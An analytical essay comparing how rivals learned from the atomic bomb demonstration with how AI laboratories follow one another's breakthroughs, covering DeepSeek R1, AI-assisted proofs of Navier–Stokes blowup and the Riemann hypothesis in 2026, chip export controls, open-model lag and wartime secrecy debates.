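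DeepSeek published the finished model, R1, on 20 January 2025, with a report on how it had made it. The method relied mainly on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems repeatedly and receives a reward for success. DeepSeek began with an ordinary language model and rewarded it for solving problems whose answers a computer could check. This alone produced long chains of reasoning, though the model sometimes switched languages halfway through. To make the output more readable, DeepSeek went back to the original model, trained it on a few thousand cleaned-up examples, and ran the reinforcement learning again. It then used about 800,000 selected answers to teach the model general skills, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning. It did not publish the training problems. Lambert concluded that the method used no explicit search, and that o1 probably didn't either.

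### Had DeepSeek followed OpenAI or got there by itself?

DeepSeek had probably begun before September, because ten weeks is very little time to start a project, train a model and release it. It already had the reinforcement-learning algorithm it would use for R1, which it had published in February 2024 in *DeepSeekMath*, a paper on mathematical reasoning. After R1 came out, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, congratulated DeepSeek and said its paper showed that it had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1.

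Chen's statement is good evidence about where DeepSeek got its methods, because he had no obvious reason to give a competitor too much credit. But it doesn't show why DeepSeek put its people to work on a reasoning model, or how much harder they worked after seeing o1. A company can discover every idea for itself and still have started looking because someone else had succeeded.

Other people at OpenAI reportedly suspected that DeepSeek had trained R1 on the output of OpenAI's models, which would have saved DeepSeek time and computing power. When DeepSeek published a peer-reviewed account of R1 in *Nature* in September 2025, it denied copying reasoning examples from those models, but acknowledged that the web pages it had used to train the underlying model would have included some AI-written text. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* quotes two outside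 researchers who found the denial credible. One of them, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, who had reviewed the paper, said he couldn't be completely sure, but that other laboratories' attempts to repeat the work suggested the published method was good enough without copied examples. OpenAI had also hidden most of o1's reasoning, the part an imitator would have wanted to copy.

In an online discussion of OpenAI's o1, one participant asked what companies could have learned from the release that they had not already learned from rumours, since OpenAI had not explained its methods. Another replied that OpenAI had let slip a few useful hints, mostly by letting people use the model. He added that other companies had not been very motivated to copy the work until then because they weren't sure how important it was or how good the results were. Jesse Hoogland, an AI safety researcher,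 had argued in a separate post that OpenAI had leaked enough to "tightly constrain the space of possibilities" despite its secrecy.

The hints explain R1 by design information and the motivation explains it by the feasibility effect, and R1's costs help a little in choosing between the two. According to Scientific American, DeepSeek spent the equivalent of $294,000 on the training that turned its existing language model into R1, and about $6 million on the language model itself. Salaries and abandoned experiments would add to that, but the reasoning stage was still cheap for a company that already had a good model. DeepSeek therefore did not need much confidence of success to make the attempt worthwhile. If o1 changed DeepSeek's behaviour, it probably did so by making reasoning the top priority and giving staff a reason to persist after disappointing early runs. Lambert also thinks that technical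 recipes seldom stay exclusive, because leaks or the motivation of "a proof of concept" normally spread the knowledge.

The longer chronology offers some support for this. Press reports date the invention of OpenAI's method to the summer of 2023. Rivals had months of rumours and published papers to go on, but none released a comparable model before OpenAI did. Within about four months of the o1 preview, several had. Alibaba, another Chinese company, had released QwQ, and Google had released an experimental reasoning model in December 2024. Moonshot, also Chinese, introduced Kimi 1.5 on the same day as R1. Anthropic released a reasoning model in February 2025.

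However, the releases could also have clustered because the technology had become ready. Lambert notes that this kind of training needs a very strong language model to start from, and DeepSeek did not release V3, the model underneath R1, until December 2024. One commentator wondered at the time why a Chinese company with fewer chips had beaten Google and Anthropic. He suggested that the two companies might be working through safety questions, or that Anthropic already had a reasoning model and was using its output to train the models it sold. If so, the public release dates would be weak evidence of when Anthropic decided to build one.

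The release of o1 probably sped up work that several companies had already begun, though nobody has shown by how much. R1's effect on everyone else is easier to see, but it did not come from learning that such a model was feasible, because DeepSeek gave away both the method and the model. DeepSeek also charged about a twenty-seventh of OpenAI's price for use, and its licence let other developers train on R1's output. Huan Sun, a computer scientist at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that almost all of the year's work on reinforcement learning in language models might have been inspired by R1 in some way.

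### A rumour about mathematics

The 2026 case began with a proof of feasibility that was partly false. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. One concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians wanted to know whether the equations allow a singularity, or blowup, in which a fluid that starts out moving smoothly reaches infinite speed somewhere within a finite time.

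On 1 September 2026, OpenAI heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. OpenAI writes in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that the rumour and the sharply better performance of a model it was still training inspired it to try that model on all the open Millennium problems at once. It divided AI agents (copies of the model that work on their own and exchange messages) into groups and gave them every version of each problem. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that blowup could never happen, and others tried to prove that it could.

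About a hundred agents first settled an easier question about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. That persuaded the company that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, so it moved agents there from the other Millennium problems. A group of about 10,000 agents finished the proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026).

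The rumour that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had solved a Millennium problem was false. After most of a year of slow progress with AI models from several companies, including OpenAI's, they had proved that the Euler equations can blow up when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. They also had an unverified proof for an easier version of Navier–Stokes. OpenAI committed thousands of agents because it believed the rumour, and within five days it had solved the problem itself.

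Simon Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, compares this with computer security, where a rumour of an undiscovered flaw can now be enough for someone to set AI agents looking for it. He asks whether just knowing that an unpublished solution exists might now lead people to spend millions of dollars trying to be first. Norbert Wiener had thought that knowing a problem has an answer takes a scientist halfway to it. The rumour gave OpenAI less help than that because it didn't reveal whether the equations blow up, so the company had to pay for searches for both answers.

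OpenAI's effort is a better example of a feasibility effect than anything DeepSeek did, because OpenAI names the rumour as one of its reasons and started work the same day. But its other reason was its new model, and a company with a much stronger model would have tried it on famous problems sooner or later. Rivalry probably mattered as well. When OpenAI finished, it believed that Alpöge and Buckmaster had solved Navier–Stokes first, and it offered to acknowledge this in a joint announcement. It had spent millions on a problem it thought somebody else had already solved, so it must have wanted something other than the solution. Willison thinks OpenAI saw an opportunity to show how powerful its latest model was. He also reports that it was willing to include Buckmaster as an author of a paper on its result, but not Alpöge, because it competes with Alpöge's employer.

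### What had OpenAI heard?

It is disputed whether OpenAI had more than the rumour. Buckmaster said that information about the pair's progress had reached the company before it sent its first prompt, and Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports his allegation that it then adopted their method. The two mathematicians had also been putting their drafts into Codex, an OpenAI programming tool, throughout the project. Buckmaster said he asked whether the company had trained its model on those sessions and got no answer.

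Bubeck denied that OpenAI had used the pair's prompts or proofs. In its published account, the company said that none of its researchers or agents had seen the work before its release. It added that it thought it unlikely, but could not rule out, that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) treated this as a question of trust, since many researchers now use a potential competitor's tools to work on unpublished discoveries.

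The proofs don't settle the matter. Bubeck acknowledged that OpenAI's approach to Navier–Stokes was similar to the pair's, although its approach to Euler was completely different. But Quanta Magazine found that both sides had relied heavily on published work by two Spanish mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Their technique adds up infinitely many layers, each a harmless solution of the equations, so that the total blows up. Until 2026 it had worked only with an outside force too irregular for the prize's rules. OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet, so they could have found the technique without Buckmaster's drafts.

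The rumour also changed the plans of the people it was about. Alpöge and Buckmaster had a checked proof for Euler by 22 August and intended to spend longer making it readable. Once they learned that OpenAI was working on something similar, they published late on 7 September, and Buckmaster apologised for the state of one of the three papers. OpenAI announced its own proof about twelve hours later. Buckmaster had explained the main ideas by telephone to the mathematician Terence Tao (2026), who regretted that the pair had to release their work far earlier than planned.

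### From Navier–Stokes to Riemann

On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger result. OpenAI's proof had allowed a smooth outside force to act on the fluid. Theirs needs no force, so the fluid reaches infinite speed through its own motion. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) credits the proof to Alpöge and Buckmaster, with heavy use of AI.

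Alpöge also announced that day that he and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. The hypothesis states that the important zeros of the zeta function all lie on a single line, and it determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. On 21 November, the community of mathematicians that maintains Lean confirmed the proof.

A rival achieved these successes ten weeks after OpenAI's demonstration. The order of events suggests that the demonstration was at most one influence on them.

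| Date in 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic, Alpöge and Buckmaster |
|---|---|---|
| By 13 August | | Claude improves a bound on the zeros of the zeta function during an attempt on the Riemann hypothesis |
| 15–22 August | | Breakthrough on the Euler equations, then a checked proof |
| 1–5 September | Hears the rumour, tries all open Millennium problems, solves Navier–Stokes | |
| 7–8 September | Announces Navier–Stokes | Publish the Euler result early |
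| 6 October | Announces a result on Stepanov determinants | Start of the timeline in Alpöge's note on Riemann |
| 16 November | | End of Alpöge's timeline |
| 20 November | | Announce Riemann and the stronger Navier–Stokes result |

Alpöge and Buckmaster had already done most of the work on Navier–Stokes. They had been studying fluid blowup for about a year, and removing the outside force was their obvious next step regardless of what OpenAI did. OpenAI's proof may have reassured them that full Navier–Stokes was within reach, or made them keener to outdo OpenAI after a bitter quarrel, but there is no visible sign that it changed their direction.

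Anthropic had also tried the Riemann hypothesis before OpenAI's announcement. According to Anthropic, Jarred Sumner, a staff member who is not a mathematician, told an unreleased version of Claude that summer to "take a real stab" at it. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and about 60 copies of Claude spent a day and a half on the problem. They did not prove the hypothesis, but they raised the proportion of zeros proven to lie on the critical line from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent. Alpöge was one of the two mathematicians who then studied the proof of this result.

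This is strong evidence of parallel work. At least one person at Anthropic thought the hypothesis worth attempting when only one Millennium problem had been solved. But the attempt was small, at 31 million tokens (the word fragments in which a model's output is measured), while OpenAI used about 130 billion on Navier–Stokes, some four thousand times as many. Anthropic also wrote in August that it did not expect Claude's techniques to lead to a proof of the whole hypothesis. The September result could still have helped turn an employee's speculative project into a serious campaign. To test that, we would need to know how much computing power Anthropic gave the problem before and after 8 September.

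Sumner mostly contributed encouragement, with messages such as "keep going". Anthropic thinks this helped Claude get past some initial scepticism, which may have come from training texts about how hard such problems are. If so, a model trained on reports that AI has solved a Millennium problem might search longer before stopping work on the next one, and the feasibility effect would influence models as well as the laboratories that own them.

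The clearest trace of OpenAI in the Riemann proof is design information rather than proof of feasibility. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the timeline in Alpöge's note starts with OpenAI's 6 October announcement about Stepanov determinants. Alpöge describes his argument as a descendant of Stepanov's method, which mathematicians had long used to prove a simpler relative of the hypothesis. So he seems to have taken a mathematical idea, or at least a prompt to revisit one, from a competitor's publication, and had a proof less than six weeks later. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that OpenAI released 706 mathematical results at once in October, so rivals had plenty of material to study as well as an impressive demonstration.

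Alpöge's release gave OpenAI much less to work with. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that Alpöge published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code with no comments. He held back a prose version of more than 250,000 pages and admitted that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument. Every step was public and a computer could confirm it, but no one could yet explain the whole proof. For the time being, a rival laboratory could learn mainly that its own models might be able to do something similar.

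The announcement also came a day after Anthropic's shares began trading. Alpöge rejects the cynical explanation for the timing. But both companies benefit from appearing to be ahead, which is a reason to be cautious about their own accounts of why and when they took up a problem.

Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote a draft proof of the hypothesis, more than 900 pages long, without AI and showed it to other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. Ravi Vakil of Stanford University made the draft public a few hours after the announcement, although Masullo says it is far from ready. As with Buckmaster in September, news of a competitor led to the release of unfinished work but can't have been the reason for doing the work.

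### How far beliefs moved

Numerical forecasts of success exist for mathematics but not for the bomb, and many come from Metaculus, a website that collects predictions. In July 2026 its users expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the 2040s, and a week before the announcement they expected one in 2035. Over the same months OpenAI had solved Navier–Stokes and published hundreds of other results, which probably made people more confident, but not nearly confident enough. Mowshowitz cautions that many forecasters don't keep their predictions up to date, which would make the site's forecasts lag behind what its users believed. Experts did no better. Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof, and a panel of forecasters with strong records gave only a 10 per cent chance that another Millennium problem would be solved before the end of the year.

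Mowshowitz quotes an observer who saw a betting market change abruptly after 20 November. In about a week, its odds that P versus NP, a different Millennium problem, would be resolved before 2028 rose from 5 per cent to more than 50. P versus NP asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answer it can quickly check. He thinks the rise was an overreaction, but that 5 per cent had been too low. Nothing about P versus NP itself had changed, so the whole movement came from what people had learned about AI from the Riemann result. A laboratory that agrees with the bettors can act more cheaply than any government could in 1945, because it already owns the chips and can stop the search after a few days if it finds nothing.

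## How far does the comparison between the bomb and AI hold?

Governments learned from Hiroshima that an atomic bomb was possible, but very little about how to build one. Rival laboratories usually learn much more about the method from an AI demonstration and less about what is possible, because they had mostly guessed that already. They may also own the equipment they need to use what they learn, which no government outside the United States did in 1945.

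### What a rival can learn

An atomic bomb either explodes or fizzles. Language models improve by degrees, so when a company announces a record score on a test, its rivals learn that this score is attainable, but not whether a much higher one is, or whether the model is good at work the test leaves out. In terms of the bet, a new record raises p to 1 only for that score, whereas Hiroshima did so for a working bomb. Most AI demonstrations are therefore less informative than Hiroshima, although rivals see many of them and can plot a trend. The mathematical results of 2026 are closer to the bomb, since a proof is either valid or it isn't.

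AI companies can also settle many of their doubts about a new method privately, because training a small model with it often gives them a fair idea of what a large one would do. An atomic bomb could not be tested at small scale in this way, since uranium below the critical mass does not explode. A company that has run such trials has less to learn from a rival's success.

A company can learn far more about a rival's method, however, if the rival releases its model. Soviet scientists had some debris to analyse after the American hydrogen bomb test of March 1954, but a company with access to a competitor's model can ask it any number of questions and train its own model on the answers, which is called distillation. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) uses more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents to describe increasingly sophisticated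 uses of the technique. OpenAI and Anthropic now try to prevent it. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), their safeguards are partly why the Chinese company Z.AI missed its November date for a new flagship model. The claim comes from one anonymous source, but if it is true, the answers must have been useful. Rivals cannot distil a model that stays inside the company that built it. OpenAI solved Navier–Stokes with a model it was still training, so its rivals could read the proof but could not question the model.

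Staff who leave also take knowledge with them. British and French scientists did so after 1945, but they went home to countries that had no plants for making bomb material. AI researchers often move to a direct competitor with plenty of chips. Several of the people who made GPT-3 left OpenAI to found Anthropic, and one commentator guessed that the new company had matched GPT-3 internally by the middle of 2021. Those researchers can't have learned much from the public demonstration of a model they had built themselves. When a follower hires such people, it therefore learns less from a demonstration, and it is harder to tell afterwards why it succeeded.

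Proof changes little for a rival that already believed an approach would work. The feasibility effect should therefore be small when a leading company releases a better version of what everyone is building, and largest when an approach succeeds that most people had dismissed. GPT-3 came close to the second case for Google, which had underrated scale. The Riemann proof may be another example, since a week earlier forecasters had expected to wait until 2035 for one. Rivals who had dismissed an approach also have the most catching up to do, because they have no half-finished project of their own. So the demonstrations that change the most minds may also give the leader the longest lead.

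Finally, an AI demonstration can mislead. The physicists at Farm Hall suspected a bluff for a few hours, but nobody could still believe that after seeing the photographs of Hiroshima. An AI company can choose its best examples from hundreds of attempts, or leave out how much people helped. In December 2023 Google published a video in which its Gemini model seemed to respond to live video and speech, but staff had given it still pictures and written prompts. Similarly, if Buckmaster is right in the Navier–Stokes dispute that OpenAI adopted his method, which the company denies, OpenAI's agents did less on their own than the announcement suggested, and a rival would be wrong to expect the same from its own agents. The risk of being misled makes a demonstration less informative, but not necessarily less likely to spur rivals to act, since OpenAI itself started work because of a false rumour.

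### Uranium then, chips now

Ord points out that American and British control of the world's high-grade uranium ore could never have lasted, because low-grade ore is so abundant. Isotope-separation plants also became cheaper after the war, when small teams in the Soviet Union and the United States got centrifuges to work. These separated isotopes about 50 times as efficiently as the wartime methods. Ord thinks centrifuges could have worked during the war, since the improvements were minor and used existing engineering. AI has also become cheaper to copy. Cottier estimates that newer chips were the main reason Meta's copy of GPT-3 cost much less than the original.

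A country that did not want enriched uranium had little use for an enrichment plant, so nobody had one before deciding to build a bomb. Construction accounted for 89 per cent of the cost of the American gaseous diffusion plant. Companies, by contrast, built their data centres to train many models and serve customers, and they can switch the chips to a new problem the same day or rent chips from someone else. So a laboratory with enough computing power can act on an AI demonstration more easily than any government could act on Hiroshima.

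A laboratory without advanced chips may be worse off than the Soviet Union was without uranium. Soviet geologists could look for ore in their own mountains and in Eastern Europe, but few firms can make the most advanced chips, and the United States restricts their export to China. Chinese companies had got round the restrictions by using chips in other countries' data centres over the internet. The Commerce Department bureau responsible for export controls says that a rule that came into force on 19 November 2026 is meant to prevent this (BIS, 2026).

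Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the rule. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. The threshold is 12 million in total processing performance, an official measure of computing capacity. That equals roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, far fewer than a leading laboratory uses to train a model. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't avoid the rule by spreading the work over several sites. Centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies.

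Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, usually puts out a major release about every six months. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that the company expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. That is the worst case, and the rule allows for licences. Z.AI's next flagship model, which was already late, could slip into 2027.

The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reports that Chinese developers are losing access to chips and to American models at the same time. Access to one can partly make up for losing the other. Reuters notes that distillation could undercut the chip controls, since a developer that learns from a finished model needs less computing power. Better design can also help make up for a shortage of chips. On 23 November Z.AI released a model with 750 billion parameters that the company says performs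 like models three or four times the size.

### How far behind are the followers?

The easiest followers to measure are the developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The best of these models are Chinese. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time between the release of each major open model and the first day the public could use a closed model that scored as well. Several flagship models were roughly two to six months behind at release. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, was 175. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights became public on 4 November. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days, because no open model had beaten it in the 29 days since.

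Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measured how far open AI models lagged behind closed ones on every day from January to late May 2026, so its average includes the waits between releases. The lag averaged four months, compared with three months from January 2023 to October 2025. Epoch used a lenient test, counting an open model as having caught up unless the closed model was better by a statistically significant margin. When it required the open model to have the higher estimated score, the lag grew to six months.

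Other estimates are similar. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks the models can complete. The lag may be a little longer in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares Z.AI's GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that British government testers found a gap of four to seven months.

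All of these estimates of how far open models lag could be too low. Epoch warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers work harder at improving scores on public ones. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 tests to compare the two kinds, and finds that open models are four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. The leading companies also have unreleased models. On the other hand, these comparisons leave out the leader's closest rivals, which are other closed companies.

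### Three intervals, no trend

Although a gap in scores shows how far one group of developers trails another, only a few cases show how long a rival takes to match a particular breakthrough.

| Proof | First replication | Interval | Another defensible answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima, August 1945 | Soviet test, August 1949 | about 49 months | nearly 7 years, from the restart of Soviet research in 1942 |
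| GPT-3 paper, May 2020 | Meta's OPT-175B, May 2022 | 23 months | about 7 months, when DeepMind trained Gopher in secret |
| o1 preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek's R1, January 2025 | 130 days | 10 weeks, to DeepSeek's own preview |

The intervals in the third column fall from four years to four months. Extending that trend is risky because the intervals depend heavily on what counts as a replication, as the last column shows. The middle interval is especially uncertain. Cottier, whose definition produced the 23 months, later said that he would probably no longer count OPT-175B as a successful replication. GLM-130B, a Chinese model that he thought was probably better than GPT-3, came out three months after OPT-175B.

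The followers also had very different amounts of work left to do. The Soviet Union had to find uranium and build an industry. Meta had to train a large model from scratch. DeepSeek only had to add a fairly cheap stage of training to a language model it was making anyway. Each follower's work cost less than the previous one's, and the intervals may have shortened only for that reason. A breakthrough in 2027 that needed a data centre nobody else had built could take longer to match than GPT-3 did.

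The followers also didn't all try equally hard. Stalin gave the bomb priority over the whole economy, while Meta waited more than a year before starting on OPT-175B. Later nuclear history shows how much effort can matter. In Ord's table of dates, France tested a fission bomb in 1960 and China in 1964, but China had a fusion bomb by 1967, a year before France.

### How long would a leader have for safety work?

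Ord thinks a company that publicly demonstrated a much more capable kind of AI would have very little time to learn to control it before others caught up. Even with security as good as at Los Alamos, he argues, the key ideas would leak within two months to two years, as they did from the American and British projects. Rivals would then be just behind, with "almost no lead time" left for safety. He therefore objects to proposals to make AI powerful first and work out safety just before it reaches general intelligence, and concludes that safety research has to happen alongside the rest of the work.

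Ord's conclusion is sensible, but the bomb supports it less well than he suggests. Moscow had a summary of the MAUD report within two months, but the leak did not put the Soviet Union close behind. The Soviet bomb came almost eight years later, because the country had hardly any uranium, no production plants and a war to fight. Ord's argument works for AI only if rivals already have the equipment.

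The main reason to think that computing power would lengthen a leading AI developer's lead is that followers struggle to get enough of it. *Drivers of large language model diffusion* (Cottier, 2022) identifies access to computing power as the main obstacle for GPT-3's followers, such as EleutherAI. It also estimates that Meta would have saved only about two weeks if OpenAI had published its training software. If the next breakthrough takes a thousand times as much computing power as GPT-3, most of the world will face the same obstacle as EleutherAI.

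Slower releases alone would add little to the leader's advantage: about three months on average if a trailing developer released a model once a year instead of every six months. A model that starts two months behind the leader, as Kimi K3.1 Pro did, falls another month behind every month until its successor arrives. Its developer is therefore five months behind on average with a release every six months, and eight months behind with one a year, provided that each new model still starts only two months back. The leader would gain more if a shortage of chips also made each new model weaker, which seems likely.

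How long a lead lasts also depends on who is following. The November rule slows down Chinese companies, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have enormous computing power and can buy more. They can count on a lead of months at most over one another. Ten weeks after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, Anthropic's Claude and its collaborators had produced two results at least as impressive, though much of that work had begun earlier. Export controls might give American companies as a group a lead of a year or more over China, but no single company could use that time for safety unless its American rivals slowed down as well.

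A company that is four months ahead and pauses for four months has no lead left, so if it wants to stay ahead it can use only part of that time. It can start the pause before the announcement, since the interval in the table begins only when the public finds out. But it can't measure its lead with any confidence. For most of 2021, OpenAI could have believed that nobody had matched GPT-3, while DeepMind already had a better model and hadn't told anyone.

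## Can the fact that something works be kept secret?

DeepMind could keep quiet about Gopher for a year because a language model is only a file on its owner's computers. The Americans could not hide the bomb for long if they meant to use it, but they could choose when to reveal it and whom to tell first. Some of the people in charge began arguing about these choices almost a year before Hiroshima.

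### The argument before the bombing

Vannevar Bush and James Conant had designed much of the project's secrecy but did not expect it to last. Gosling records that in September 1944 they told Stimson the government would have to release selected information, because a free country could not keep the secret for long. They developed the argument in a memorandum at the end of the month. *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005) cites two historians who think Bush and Conant wanted to correct Roosevelt's "cavalier" belief that Britain and America could keep a monopoly after the war.

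The Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control* summarises their proposal. They thought the Soviet Union could build a bomb in three or four years. To prevent an arms race, they wanted countries to exchange all their scientific information under an international organisation, whose inspectors could enter any atomic laboratory, industrial plant or military site. According to *Biological Warfare* (2012), they also worked openly on regulating germ weapons while secretly using the subject to try out rules for the bomb.

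Niels Bohr wanted to approach the Soviet government before the bomb was ready. His *Open Letter to the United Nations* (Bohr, 1950) includes parts of his wartime memoranda. He reasoned that no country would be safe from "a competition prepared in secrecy" unless every country opened its factories to inspection, and that countries would agree to this only if they trusted one another. He thought an early offer might create that trust. In March 1945 he warned that if the Americans waited until they had a bomb, the same offer might look like an attempt at coercion.

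By Ord's account, Bohr convinced Roosevelt, but Churchill rejected the idea outright. In September 1944 the two leaders agreed in *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* not to inform the world about the bomb, and ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities. Ord thinks they had little to lose by telling Moscow, since its spies were already supplying the technology. He is right in hindsight, but neither leader knew how little they had to lose.

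Much of the disagreement was about how long a secret would protect the United States. Groves thought the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. After the war, *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman* gave a wide range that included almost everyone's estimate.

| Forecast by | Date | Time the Soviet Union would need |
|---|---|---|
| Bush and Conant | September 1944 | 3 or 4 years |
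| Franck's committee in Chicago | June 1945 | 3 or 4 years to overcome the American head start, 8 to 10 to draw level |
| Groves | 1945 | 20 years |
| Patterson | September 1945 | 4 to 20 years |

The Soviet test came four years after Hiroshima. Someone who expected the monopoly on the bomb to last twenty years had good reason to protect it, but might reasonably have traded it for an agreement if they had expected only four.

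### A reason to say nothing

The Chicago committee, chaired by the physicist James Franck, made a case for keeping the bomb secret. One member, Leo Szilard, had campaigned since 1939 to stop physicists publishing their work on chain reactions. *The Franck Report* (1945) predicted that an arms race would begin "in earnest not later than the morning after our first demonstration" of the bomb. Stalin ordered an all-out Soviet bomb program two weeks after Hiroshima.

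Two months before Hiroshima, the committee considered two possibilities. If the great powers could agree to control atomic weapons, the committee thought a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust that such an agreement needed. It would be better to show the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. If agreement was hopeless, the committee thought the United States should avoid the feasibility effect by delaying any demonstration. Without one, other countries would enter the race reluctantly, relying on "guesswork" rather than definite knowledge that the "thing does work".

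The report also gave arguments against silence. Without a demonstration, Congress might not pay for further work, and the country would then waste the time it had gained. Other governments might also already know roughly what the Americans had achieved, and silence would then create mistrust without delaying them.

Szilard had warned James Byrnes, soon to be Truman's secretary of state, about the danger of an arms race. La Radioactivité's *The Scientists who opposed dropping atomic bombs on Japan* describes Szilard's memorandum as remarkably prescient about the race and the weapon's spread to other countries. Byrnes replied that Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars. Ord rightly calls this a terrible reason to bomb a city. But it was sound as a prediction about secrecy, because a peacetime government could hardly have spent that much without eventually explaining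 why. In July Szilard tried again with a petition to Truman. *The Atomic Bomb* says the petition raised the possibility of a catastrophic arms race after the war. Byrnes opposed it, and it never reached the president.

In May 1945, the officers and scientists on the Target Committee wanted the bomb's first use to be "sufficiently spectacular for the importance of the weapon to be internationally recognized", according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Interim Committee* (2014). The committee also looked for cities that earlier raids were likely to have spared. Groves explained that this would let the Americans measure the bomb's effects accurately, but it also made the effects easy for everyone else to see.

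Some officials and scientists proposed telling the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it. George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, suggested inviting two Soviet scientists to the New Mexico test. In the *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* (1945), Robert Oppenheimer and three other leading scientists recommended informing Russia, France and China before the bomb was used, though they could think of no harmless demonstration likely to end the war. These proposals led only to Truman's vague remark to Stalin at Potsdam, which revealed too little to build the trust that Bohr had hoped for.

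### Drawing a line

After Hiroshima, the government still had to decide how much to explain. Thousands of scientists were about to return to universities, where people would ask about their work. Groves expected their knowledge to leak, Ord says, so he commissioned the Smyth Report to release a large part of it officially. Scientists could safely discuss anything in the report, but the Espionage Act still applied to what it left out.

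He published the book to protect the information he left out. Without an official account, each scientist would have had to guess which parts of the story still had to be kept secret, and a careless remark about plutonium would have been hard to distinguish from a betrayal. But foreign governments could read the book too. Ord thinks it would have helped many countries greatly but told the Soviet Union mostly what it already knew. It still helped the Soviets confirm their spies' reports, which had sometimes been unreliable.

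William Shurcliff, a physicist who advised Bush's office and later copy-edited the Smyth Report, ably defended Groves's distinction between general knowledge and engineering detail. *Shurcliff on Secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2013) describes the seven-page memorandum he wrote defending secrecy in December 1944, because he knew of nobody who disagreed with the case against it. He accepted that the secret would not last forever, but thought it could last for many years, especially against small countries, and that those years were worth having. His job was to pass on captured information about German weapons. He had seen the Allies collect many pieces of information about a flying bomb or a guidance system but still lack the important engineering data until they captured one more or less intact.

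Shurcliff did not foresee the spies at Los Alamos, but Wellerstein thinks the Soviet programme proved him right that it is difficult to turn information into a working device. Bush passed the memorandum on, commenting that scientific exchange was inevitable but that handing over the details of weapons was not. Keeping those details secret does not, however, hide the fact that the weapon works.

### What missing papers gave away

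Secrecy can reveal that there is something to hide. Soviet scientists guessed that the Americans had a bomb project when well-known names vanished from the journals. Ord dates this to 1940, which seems early. In the summer of that year, American physicists still published their discovery of element 93, an important step towards plutonium, and the government was spending very little on uranium research.

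In the best-known case, in early 1942, Georgy Flerov, a young physicist serving in the Soviet air force, visited the university library in Voronezh to see how foreign scientists had responded to his discovery, with Konstantin Petrzhak, that uranium sometimes splits without being hit by a neutron. He found no response, and hardly anything on fission by the leading American physicists. He concluded that their work had become secret, though others may have made the same inference before him. In April he wrote to Stalin, urging the Soviet Union to resume its own work on fission. His letter did not restart the research by itself, since the government waited until September.

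Flerov noticed the silence because he was looking for replies to his own paper. Other people missed much plainer evidence. Ord points out that important results on reactors and element 93 appeared in prominent journals, and that the countries that most needed them apparently overlooked them at the time. A government that wants to hide a project might therefore do better to let its scientists keep publishing dull papers than to stop them from publishing. Ord is unsure whether the Americans could realistically have avoided revealing their project.

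### Delayed papers and unreleased models

AI companies have held back results for months, though seldom for much longer. In his case studies for Rethink Priorities, Cottier estimated that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 about seven months before it published the paper and could have published four months sooner. He thought DeepMind could have published Gopher nine months sooner. These estimates depend on guesses about how long it takes to test a model and write a paper, and he had little confidence in the one for GPT-3.

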